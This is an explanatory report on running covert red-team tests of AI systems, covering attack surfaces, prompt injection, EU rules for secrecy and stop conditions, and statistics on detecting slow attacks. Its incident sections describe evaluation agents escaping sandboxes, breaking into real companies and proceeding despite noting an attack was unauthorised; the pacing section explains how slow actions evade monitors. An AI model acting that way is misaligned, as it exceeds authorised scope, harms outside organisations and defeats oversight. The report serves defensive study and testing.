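# Secrecy, pacing and record-keeping in red-team tests of AI systems

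## Red teams, defenders and the parts of an AI system

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would, to test its defences. The practice began in military planning and moved into computer security in the 1980s. AI developers later adopted the term and broadened it. A "red-team test" of an AI system may now mean a search for flaws in its software, an attempt to make a model write something harmful, or a covert attack to test whether the organisation's staff would notice an intruder. A covert attack needs secrecy, because staff who expect an attack behave differently. It also needs exact records, because working out what the defenders missed requires knowing what the attackers did. These needs conflict, because the more closely a red team imitates a patient attacker, the less evidence it leaves to measure.

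*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

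### Who takes part, and what they want to learn

In a test of detection, the red team attacks while the blue team, the staff who monitor and defend the organisation, carries on with its normal work, usually without being told that a test is under way. A control team of a few insiders knows about the test, supervises it and can stop it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls these insiders trusted agents. Without them, a blue team that discovered the intrusion might call the police or shut down a service, and a real intruder who arrived in the same week might be mistaken for a tester.

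An online shop that sells kitchen appliances might answer its customers through an AI agent. The agent reads the shop's documents, calls tools that look up orders and pay refunds, and keeps notes on each customer. If the shop wants a list of weaknesses, it hires testers to probe as many parts of the system as time allows, generally with the engineers' knowledge. The testers don't need to avoid detection.

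If the shop worries about what the agent might write, the testers instead try prompts that could make it insult a customer or give dangerous advice. The transcript shows the result, and no defender has to act. Much of what the public knows as AI red-teaming is this kind of testing. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023 tried to get eight language models to misbehave, for instance to state a wrong answer to a maths problem with confidence or give away a fake credit card number. CSET notes that some experts consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the older sense of breaking into something.

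A test of detection examines the blue team and its instruments instead. The red team picks a goal, such as obtaining refunds that the shop does not owe, and pursues it while the defenders work as usual. The important results are which actions the blue team noticed, what it did about them, and how long it took. The time to detect is the time between a test action and the first alert or report that correctly refers to it. The red team can use an old, well-known weakness rather than find a new one. Even a failed attack is informative if it should have raised an alarm and did not.

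### The parts of an AI stack

An AI stack is a model together with its application, data sources, tools, memory, training pipeline and hosting. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI system that her kettle arrived cracked. The application, which is ordinary software, checks which account she has logged in to. It searches the shop's documents for the returns policy and the memory for notes on her earlier complaints. It then combines these with the developers' standing instructions and her message, and sends everything to a large language model. The model returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as one that looks up the order. If the application permits the request, it runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a reply. Afterwards the application may store a note in the memory that the customer received a replacement kettle in May.

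The model receives everything as one stream of text, so a sentence that an attacker has slipped into a document can affect it much as an instruction from the developers would. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is only one of the ways to attack the stack.

| Part | In the shop's support agent | What an attacker could seek there |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that writes replies and requests tools | Replies or tool requests that the developers meant to prevent; a copy of the model |
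| Application | The program that checks logins, assembles the text and permits or refuses tool requests | Ordinary software faults, such as a missing permission check |
| Data sources | Returns policy, product manuals, customers' emails | A place for text that the model will read later |
| Tools | Order lookup, refunds, outgoing email | Money, personal data, a message in the shop's name |
| Memory | Notes on each customer, kept between conversations | A foothold that outlasts one conversation |
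| Training pipeline | The past conversations and programs with which the shop adapts the model | A lasting change in the model's behaviour |
| Hosting | Servers, cloud accounts and access keys | Control of the other parts without writing a single prompt |

An attacker has no reason to prefer the parts that involve AI. Someone who wants refunds might argue with the model or plant a document, but might also steal a support clerk's password and approve the payment directly. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) bases much of its argument on this point. It adds that components that are secure on their own can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them. In the shop, a planted document that fools the model does limited damage if the application requires a clerk to approve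 every large refund. A test of the model alone would not show whether that control exists.

### Two meanings of operational security

In a test like this, operational security covers two duties. One is concealment, which means keeping the blue team from learning that a test is in progress. The control team stays small so that the shop's security staff don't find out which customer accounts belong to the red team or which month to watch especially closely.

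The other duty is to protect the shop's data and systems from the test. The refund tool moves real money, and the order lookup shows real home addresses. A document the red team plants for the test may turn up in an answer to a real customer. The red team's notes also need protection because they describe the shop's weaknesses.

The duty to conceal the test can conflict with the duty to protect people. A label reading "security test" on the planted document would protect any employee or customer who came across it, but it would also reveal the test to the blue team. Invented customer records protect real people's privacy, but an attentive analyst may notice that they are invented. The host and the red team settle such conflicts in advance in their rules of engagement, the written agreement on what the testers may do. When testers only prompt a model for harmful output, there is little need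 for concealment because nobody is watching for attacks. People still need protection, including the testers. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams limit their members' exposure to disturbing content and offer them recovery services.

### What the published tests include

Most published AI red-teaming leaves out the steps a covert test would require. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University or its Software Engineering Institute (SEI), compared the stages of an engagement reported in 99 papers on AI red-teaming with those reported in 69 papers on cyber red-teaming. They used a review that several of them had written earlier.

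None of the 99 AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the red team and its host agree on goals and limits. None reported scanning the target for ways in, analysing which vulnerabilities mattered, or exploiting conventional software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component. The 69 cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none reported exploiting an AI component.

Part of this contrast comes from how the papers were sorted. Papers about attacking a model were classed as AI and papers about attacking a network as cyber, so the figures for exploitation could hardly have been different. The absence of planning and scanning is more informative, though it concerns only what people publish. A researcher who has found a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its developers' rules, has no client to agree terms with, and a company's internal team may plan carefully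 but never write about it.

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security vendor's summary of the earlier review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI studies used only direct prompt attacks. It also reports that about 5 per cent examined databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1 per cent examined training data, and none examined the infrastructure on which models run. The summary elsewhere puts the share of jailbreaking at 85 per cent, so these numbers are best taken as rough. For the shop's stack, they would mean that nearly all the published effort went into the first row of the table.

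Omitting the pre-engagement stage does the most harm to a test of detection, because that is when the red team and the host can write down which actions the blue team should notice. Without that record, they can still show that an attack worked, but they have no agreed standard for judging whether the defenders missed something they should have reported.

### One discipline or two

Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming is a specialised development of cyber red-teaming and should grow within it. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, structured threat models (accounts of who would attack, by what means and to what end), procedures for disclosing flaws and well-maintained tools. Extending these would be quicker and cheaper than inventing substitutes. The technologies are also converging, since each new AI product puts a larger amount of conventional software around its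 model. Cyber red-teaming has already adapted to large changes such as the internet, cloud services and connected household devices.

Sinha and colleagues describe one problem that they think better coordination might have prevented. Researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and disclosed it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

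Cyber teams could in turn learn how AI models fail. A model can fail in ways nobody predicted and may respond differently to the same message, so testers have to repeat and vary their attempts. Many of its weaknesses have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, inputs altered so that an image classifier mislabels them, for over a decade with little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security also has problems without a complete fix. Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, has no general patch, so the industry fixes particular cases and layers its defences. If the shop cannot stop every prompt injection, it has more reason to test whether its staff would notice one.

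CISA's *AI Red Teaming* similarly treats red teaming as part of AI testing and evaluation, which it considers part of established software testing because AI systems are a type of software.

Others hold that AI is fundamentally different from software and needs its own institutions. Sinha and colleagues cite proposals for new centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and for separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They also report the worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young, fast-changing field. In *AI Red Teaming*, written for the vendor TrojAI, Peterson (2025) stresses that models behave unpredictably, absorb unintended biases and can be manipulated in subtle ways, and that these risks are hard to find with standard testing methods.

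Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the line between an AI problem and a software problem and take the easiest path. This is persuasive wherever there is an attacker, but less so for harm that needs no intruder, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to a distressed user. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did such work or worked closely with it, including content moderators and product managers. They excluded two candidates who tested AI for textile manufacturing because those tests did not concern harm to users. A network intrusion exercise bears little resemblance to the work these interviewees do, and the case for separate institutions is strongest here.

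Majumdar and colleagues want AI teams to draw on cybersecurity's experience, but they criticize both fields for reducing red-teaming to attacking systems. They think red-teaming should begin before anyone builds a system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

The argument for merging is stronger when the goal is to measure detection, because the blue team guards the whole system. The first sign of a manipulated support agent may well appear outside the model, as an odd payment in the accounts.

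### What changed in 2026

Guidance published in 2026 describes several of the missing stages. The OWASP GenAI Security Project, part of a non-profit foundation for software security, issued version 1.0 of an eight-phase manual through its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* initiative. According to NeuralTrust (2026), a vendor that contributed to it, the manual begins with objectives and rules of engagement. Testers then gather information about the target and map every point at which someone could reach or influence it. These phases correspond closely to the planning, scanning and analysis that none of the 99 AI papers reported. In a later phase, testers examine whether a compromise can outlast one chat session by corrupting an agent's memory or tools.

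The manual does not involve the blue team until the final phase, when testers pair each confirmed exploit with a way to detect it, which goes into the defenders' monitoring rules. This improves the defences for next time but does not measure whether anyone noticed the attack while it was happening. The metrics NeuralTrust names include the attack success rate and the false-positive rate, but not the time to detect. In July 2026 the manual was still a draft, open for public comment.

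MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has brought the two fields closer together. Its ATLAS catalogue describes how adversaries attack AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 new case studies, with wider coverage of agents. The project also produced its first scenarios for emulating attacks, including prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot, and planned to connect them to Caldera, MITRE's platform for automated attack emulation. In October, MITRE added AI-focused techniques to the enterprise-network section of its older ATT&CK catalogue, which cyber red teams commonly use to plan their work (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

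Another complaint about AI red-teaming is that it has little connection to real harm. SEI's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a March slide deck, repeats this complaint and the charge that testers attack the model instead of the system, but it relies on the 2025 review and adds no newer evidence. In September the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) released a new list of the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models, and its contributors checked their ranking against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity singled out excessive agency, now third on the list, as the risk on which expert opinion and the incident data agree most clearly. An agent has excessive agency when it has more tools or permissions than its work requires, as the shop's agent would if it could pay refunds of any size without being asked.

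The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still gathering views on the security of AI agents. Its request for information, summarised by the law firm Pillsbury, covered red-teaming before deployment and logging and incident response afterwards, with comments due in March 2026. ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government contracting, reported that NIST planned to issue guidance in the following months. The comparison of 99 and 69 papers recorded what teams had reported doing. A new count of that kind would be needed to show whether practice has caught up with the OWASP and MITRE publications, which set out what teams should do or could use.

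## Keeping a test secret and keeping it safe

Financial regulators in Europe have published detailed rules for the planning stage that AI red-teaming papers leave out. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), large banks, stock exchanges, insurers and other important financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration tests. Testers attack the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, using the methods of criminals or states that might plausibly target it. Test managers from a supervising authority oversee each test. The European Central Bank's handbook, the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), explains how to run one. The regulation has no special provisions for AI, but it covers any computer system that supports a critical function, which could include a bank's AI agent.

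### Why the defenders should not know

The European Commission argues for secrecy in recital 9 of the regulation (Official Journal, L series, 2025/1190, 18 June 2025). Security staff who know about a planned or ongoing test will probably be more observant than usual, which changes the result.

An analyst at the kitchen-appliance shop who usually spends ten seconds on an odd refund might spend ten minutes on it if she expected a test that month. The test would then measure how fast a forewarned team finds an intruder, and the shop's managers would probably think the shop was safer than it is.

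The Commission presents this as likely and cites no experiment that compares warned and unwarned teams. The reasoning is still strong for a test of detection, because such a test partly measures the defenders' attention. It is much weaker for a search for software flaws, because a permission check that is missing from the code is missing whether or not anyone is watching for attackers.

Secrecy is also never complete. The ECB describes three years as the normal interval between tests, so a bank's security staff can guess that one is coming. But they don't know the date, the route of attack or which accounts belong to the testers.

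### Who knows, and what happens if someone notices

The regulation restricts knowledge of a test to the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the supervising authority and the company that researches likely attackers. The control team should be as small as possible, but its members need to be senior enough to make decisions about risk and have access to the management board. A junior engineer who knows about the test but cannot stop it increases the risk of a leak without making the test safer.

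The ECB advises placing members of the control team at the top of the chain through which staff report security incidents, so that a serious alarm from the blue team reaches somebody who knows about the test. It also suggests that the control team's members sign non-disclosure agreements.

Everyone involved uses a code name where possible. An accountant who saw "red team" at the top of an invoice or calendar entry could tell the security staff about the test. The ECB also wants the tested firm to have a code name, so that documents about the firm's weaknesses do not identify it.

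The testers meet the control team and the test managers at least weekly to report on the past week's activities and those they expect in the coming week. The ECB also strongly recommends daily contact, especially in critical phases. These reports let the control team recognise the test when the blue team sees part of it. The testers also watch for signs that the blue team has noticed them and report these too.

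Suppose an analyst at the shop finds one of the testers' customer accounts and concludes that it is fraudulent. Under the EU rules, the control team must be told. If her report sets off a wider response, the control team limits that response where necessary, for instance before anyone contacts the police or alerts other companies through an information-sharing platform. It then consults the testers and proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test managers must approve. They may agree to tell the analyst about the test so that she doesn't tell her colleagues about it.

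Containment protects outsiders from a false alarm, but it also cuts the measurement short. The shop learns when the analyst noticed the account, but not whether she would have called the right people next. The control team therefore needs to record when she reported the account and what she said before it intervenes. If secrecy fails altogether, the test managers may declare the test invalid. The firm can still continue for its own benefit, but without official recognition.

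### Rules of engagement and stop conditions

The testers put the rules of engagement into a written plan, and the control team and the authority approve it before the attack begins. For the shop's AI support agent, the work might go as follows:

1. The shop decides which functions the testers may attack and names the systems behind them. The support agent, the document store and the refund tool are in scope. The servers of the shop's payment company are not.
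2. Both sides agree on which methods to allow. The EU rules forbid unauthorised destruction of equipment, uncontrolled changes to data, deliberate interruption of critical functions, attacks on systems outside the agreed scope and unauthorised disclosure of results. The ECB adds blackmail, threats and bribery. The plan also sets ethical limits on deceiving staff and explains how the testers will protect people's privacy.
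3. The testers describe each scenario, including the attacker they are imitating, the goal, the expected path and the schedule. A suitable goal would be a refund to an account that the control team owns, so that nobody loses money. The plan also lists any leg-ups the testers may need.
4. Both sides agree on how to reach one another, including at night and at weekends if the testers work then.
5. They decide what will stop the test, who may give the order and who may approve a restart.
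6. They agree on the clean-up. The testers remove their software, close their channels into the system, and securely delete passwords and other data that they collected. The ECB advises waiting with this, if possible, until the two teams have replayed the attack together.

The regulation also calls for "scope and date kill switches", which disable the testers' tools outside the agreed systems or after the agreed date. They work even if a tester makes a mistake or forgets to stop a program.

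The European rules divide the power to stop or alter a test among several people, depending on what has gone wrong.

| Event | Who acts | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| A staff member detects the testers | Control team, after consulting the testers | Propose a way to continue in secret, for the test managers to approve |
| A system has suffered damage or might do so | Control team | Order a temporary or complete halt at any time |
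| Data, assets or critical functions face exceptional risk | Control team lead | Suspend the test |
| A real intruder turns up | Control team lead, after consulting the test managers | Suspend or change the test |
| The testers find a critical vulnerability | Control team, in close consultation with the test managers | Start fixing it with as little disturbance to the test as possible |
| The test cannot otherwise continue | Control team lead, with the authority's approval | Let the testers and blue team work together within limits |

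The control team must also plan for harm that the blue team might do. An analyst who shuts down the refund system to stop a supposed thief is doing her job, but every customer waiting for a refund will have to wait longer.

A stop condition works best if it describes something a person can observe, such as "Stop if a reply containing our planted text reaches a real customer." This leaves a tester much less room to argue for continuing than "Stop if the test becomes dangerous," which requires her to judge the danger while she is absorbed in the attack.

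### Telling the test from a real attack

Deconfliction is the work of finding out whether suspicious activity belongs to the test or to a real attacker. The control team does it because the blue team cannot ask the testers directly without learning of the test. It can proceed in four steps:

1. A member of the control team receives the details of an alert, such as the time, the account and the system involved. She obtains them through the normal reporting chain, so the question doesn't reveal anything.
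2. She compares them with the operator log, the testers' timed record of their own actions.
3. If the details match, she checks whether the action was within the agreed scope. If it was, she lets the blue team continue without help. If not, she stops the testers.
4. If the details do not match, she treats the activity as a real attack. She suspends the test, so that the testers' traces don't confuse the investigation, and tells the blue team whatever it needs to know. She does the same if the log is too vague to settle the matter.

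A 2023 case shows why the control team needs information early. In its SILENTSHIELD programme, CISA imitates a foreign state and attacks US government agencies without notice, then works openly with the defenders. Its red team entered one large agency through a web server that had gone three months without the patch for a known vulnerability. The team promptly told the agency's trusted agents about the server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch.

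About two weeks after the red team got in, a popular open-source tool added code for exploiting the flaw. CISA then found that an unknown third party had exploited the same flaw, and on 2 February 2023 CISA added it to its public catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack. CISA's wording does not make clear whether the third party entered this agency's server or used the flaw elsewhere.

The case for telling the control team early holds in either event. The red team had shown that an outsider could get in, and the trusted agents were the people who could ask for a repair without exposing the test. The assessment lasted about eight months, so if the red team had saved the flaw for its final report, the server could have stayed vulnerable long after anyone could download the means to attack it. Early notice also helps with deconfliction. If another party may have used the same entrance,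 somebody has to know when the red team used it in order to recognise that party's traces.

Telling the trusted agents about a flaw can disrupt the test, because a patch can close the route that the testers are using and an urgent order to install it may make the blue team curious. According to CISA, the agency also failed to investigate the affected servers thoroughly. An investigation would have found indicators of compromise, should have led to a full incident response, and quite possibly would have exposed the red team. If outsiders can reach a serious flaw, leaving it open is worse than losing part of a test.

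Early notice did not prevent the two-week delay. The agency could have used the rules of engagement to set a deadline for urgent patches and to have the control team lead step in if the deadline was missed.

In the later, open phase of the same assessment, CISA's team helped the agency's staff separate the events the red team had caused from other events. Those other events pointed to unexpected behaviour in the network or software, or possibly to a real adversary.

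### Consent from providers, and customers' data

The shop can authorise an attack on its own systems, but much of its AI stack belongs to other companies. One company may run the language model, a second the servers and a third the email service. CISA found a similar problem among government agencies. It noted that attack paths that cross from one organisation into another rarely get tested because of network ownership, legal agreements and limited vendor disclosure.

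Model providers watch for misuse, and a prompt from an authorised tester can look just like one from a criminal. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the safeguards on the company's generally available models would have blocked attacks that its models carried out in evaluations run without those safeguards. A provider that sees repeated attempts of this kind could suspend the shop's account. The support agent would then stop answering real customers, an interruption that the test's rules forbid.

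The control team has to check every provider's current terms and get written consent for anything those terms do not clearly allow. The consent should list the accounts, dates and methods covered, and whom the provider will call before suspending anything. General permission to study a model's behaviour may not cover attacking the servers it runs on.

Some developers make special arrangements with outside testers. OpenAI (2026) described evaluations in which partners received custom configurations with weaker safeguards to measure what the models could do. In August 2026, after two incidents in such evaluations, it announced a review of how it agrees on scope with partners and decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, password handling, monitoring and stop conditions. These arrangements concern tests of OpenAI's models, so a shop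 that wants to test its own support agent cannot assume they apply to it.

Consent can also change what the test measures. If the provider exempts the testers' accounts from its misuse detection, the testers avoid a defence that a real attacker would face. The shop could instead ask the provider to leave its detection on and report any alert to the control team. The EU rules allow something similar, since employees of an outside service provider may belong to the control team while others at the same company belong to the blue team. The shop should record the provider's alerts separately from its own staff's, because an alert at the provider does not show that the shop's analysts noticed anything.

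Testing can also expose customers' data. A tester who gets the support agent to reveal its input may receive a real customer's name, address and past complaints, which then remain in the testers' transcripts. If the testers use an AI model to sort the results, they may also pass those details to another company.

The testers can avoid much of this by using customer accounts that the control team created. They can keep transcripts on the shop's systems and stop after one record if that is enough to prove the point. The EU rules require secure collection, storage and disposal of the data they gather.

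Automated testers add the risk that the attack goes outside the agreed scope. An AI agent that comes across an unfamiliar company's server may continue where a human tester could call and ask, and hundreds of copies of the agent may be running at once. In 2026, agents broke into at least four real companies in this way during capability evaluations, in which developers measure how well a model can attack a target. The agents were doing much the same job as an automated red team, although the evaluations were not designed to test a blue team.

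### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had switched off several safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents on a test set called ExploitGym, in sandboxes, which are isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for solutions to their tasks, they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

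The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports figures from a review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files on a message board they had improvised.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before the break-in. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

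| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
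| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator control of the software service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving accounts and permissions | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
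| 20 July | Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies compared their evidence |

Deconfliction failed on 27 June. Responders correctly traced the activity to a test, but on-call staff let the run continue even though it had already left its scope by scanning the company's own network and using a software service as a way through it. Once staff knew the activity was "ours", they should have asked whether anyone had authorised it.

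Neither company could have reconstructed the events of 20 July alone. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found. It also reported that its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's software service and an outside account the agents had used for storage. Until then, Hugging Face had been dealing with an unknown attacker. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reported, from OpenAI's first statement, that Hugging Face's security team had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems. No control team knew about both sides, so the companies needed several days to discover that they were investigating the same incident.

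OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It stopped all use of the model that had driven most of the activity, blocked ExploitGym from running and later began moving risky work into sandboxes with two independent layers of network isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that automated monitors now read the agents' written reasoning and actions, and page staff when they find something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve its restart.

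The 30-minute rule reverses the decision of 27 June, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so a new kind of escape would be a fairer test.

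### Irregular's connection to the real internet

Irregular builds simulated networks for AI models to attack, so that developers can judge a model's abilities before releasing it. Anthropic's models were supposed to have no internet access in these tests, and were told in their instructions that they had none, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic discovered the intrusions only because of what had happened at OpenAI. On 23 July it began to review records of its own cybersecurity evaluations, and it stopped all the evaluations the same day after finding signs of internet access. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two affected organisations it could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

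In the most serious incident, a fictional company in the simulation had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Anthropic's model had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company and broke into it, gaining access to several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, a model placed harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. In the third, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

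Occasional spot checks were very unlikely to find the problem, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs in full would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives further reasons why the intrusions were hard to spot. They usually happened late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns, and the logs of a simulated attack are already full of suspicious actions. Most monitoring tools flag the legitimate attacks too. All this makes it hard to tell one attack from another, but a connection to an address outside the simulated network is much easier to recognise. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every path to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

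Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and expanded its manual review of what models do during tests. It set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers and to recheck fictional names before every run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time. Anthropic said it would monitor its evaluations continuously and check its vendors more rigorously.

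Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reports three incidents, each in a different scenario. Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, dates Irregular's account to 14 August and points out that it gives no total for attacks on real systems. OpenAI's models were also involved. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that the models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target.

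Anthropic considers its incidents more a failure of set-up and operations than of the models, and thinks that a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. This is plausible for the parts of the runs in which the model mistook real companies for part of the exercise, but it explains less about the four runs against the company with the matching name. The model eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. At OpenAI, one agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, and the attack went ahead. Written limits are necessary, but automated testers also need network barriers that hold when an agent disregards its instructions.

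An evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute shows the value of stopping a test promptly. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not how they were allowed to use the open internet. The evaluation began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff found that agents had been using real outside accounts and services. OpenAI reported that the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

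## Pace, and why slow attacks are hard to detect

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days and broke in. A red team that imitates a patient intruder works far more slowly, and its pace partly determines whether the defenders have any chance of noticing the attack. Pace covers how often the testers act, how large each action is, and how they space their actions.

Suppose the kitchen-appliance shop's AI support agent normally requests about 100 refunds a day, and the testers add 20 false claims. If they submit all 20 within an hour, that hour contains about 24 requests instead of the usual four. If they spread them evenly over the day, each hour gains less than one. The size of each refund also matters if the monitor adds up money. Twenty refunds of £5 cost the shop as much as one of £100, but a monitor that only counts requests records 20 events for the small refunds and one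 for the large refund.

### Slow compared with what

Whether 20 extra requests a day is fast or slow depends on the baseline. If customers act independently and their average rate stays constant, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The shop's 100 daily requests therefore vary by about 10 from day to day, while a large retailer's 10,000 vary by about 100. Twenty extra requests are two standard deviations at the shop but only a fifth of one at the retailer, where they are as hard to spot as two extra requests would be at the shop.

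Detection also depends on how long the detector adds up evidence. If testers add two requests a day, one day's extra requests are too few to stand out from random swings of 10. Over 100 days, the testers add 200 requests, while the random variation in the total grows only to 100. The extra requests grow in proportion to time and the random variation in proportion to the square root of time, so a long enough count can expose an attack that a single day's count would not.

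### A fixed threshold and a running score

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the count in a short period reaches a fixed limit. Walter Shewhart popularised charts of this kind for factory quality control around 1930. Their weakness for detecting slow attacks is that each decision depends only on the latest observation, as Huang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *LPD Communication*.

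Suppose the shop's alarm goes off when it receives 14 refund requests in an hour. At the normal rate of about four an hour, this happens by chance about once every 359 days. Testers who submit 20 claims in an hour set off the alarm within that hour. If they submit 20 a day, spread throughout the day, the average wait for an alarm is about 60 days. At two a day, it is 294 days, not much shorter than the 359 days with no attack.

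In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a detector that remembers. His cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running score that goes up when an observation fits an attack better than normal activity, and down when it fits normal activity better. For daily counts the update is:

new score = max(0, old score + Z), where Z = x · ln(1 + δ/λ) − δ

Here x is the day's count, λ is the normal number of events a day, δ is the number an attack would add, and ln is the natural logarithm. Z is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of seeing x events during an attack to the probability of seeing x events without one. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. The score has a floor at zero because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a large negative score, which an attack would have to cancel before it could raise an alarm.

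With λ = 100 and δ = 20, a day raises the score if it has 110 or more requests and lowers it otherwise. Over four days with 104, 118, 121 and 125 requests, the score stays at zero on the first day, then rises to 1.5, 3.6 and 6.4. With a threshold of 5.9, the alarm goes off on the fourth day, although even 125 requests is only two and a half standard deviations above normal.

### How long detection takes

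A detector with a low threshold reacts quickly but often raises false alarms. Statisticians usually fix an acceptable average time between false alarms, γ, then look for the detector with the shortest delay. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) showed that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard, which judges a detector by its average delay in the worst case.

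*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains the reasoning behind his formula for the delay. If a new score starts on every quiet day, without the floor at zero, each score has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching ln γ by luck. A threshold of ln γ therefore keeps false alarms at least γ days apart on average. For one false alarm a year, γ is 365 and the threshold is 5.9.

Once the attack begins, the average daily count rises to λ + δ, and the score gains on average

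K = (λ + δ) · ln(1 + δ/λ) − δ

a day. The delay is then roughly the evidence needed divided by the evidence gained each day, or ln γ / K. When δ is small compared with λ, K is close to δ²/2λ. Halving the pace then cuts the daily evidence to a quarter, so the delay should quadruple and the testers should complete twice as many actions before the alarm.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to a monitor that detects when a language model starts to make things up. Each token, a word or part of one, supplies about 3.5 units of evidence. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum average delay is about 1.3 tokens. The shop's refund counter gains 1.9 units a day when the testers add 20 requests a day, but only 0.02 when they add two. At two requests a day, the formula predicts a delay of 297 days, in which the testers would make 594 requests.

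### Where the simple formula fails

The figure of 297 days is far too high. At one extra request a day the formula gives 1,184 days, which is impossible because the detector goes off by chance about once a year. Lorden's result holds as γ grows while the size of the attack stays fixed. It becomes unreliable when the attack is so small that the detector gathers little evidence between false alarms.

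Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study this case. They treat the observations as continuous random noise with a small upward drift, for which exact formulas exist. With μ = δ/√λ, the threshold h and the average delay follow from:

γ = (2/μ²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

The first equation shows that a threshold of 5.9 is too high for a detector tuned to two extra requests a day. The shop would get a false alarm only about once in 50 years. If it accepts one false alarm a year, it can lower the threshold to 2.4 and detect the attack much sooner.

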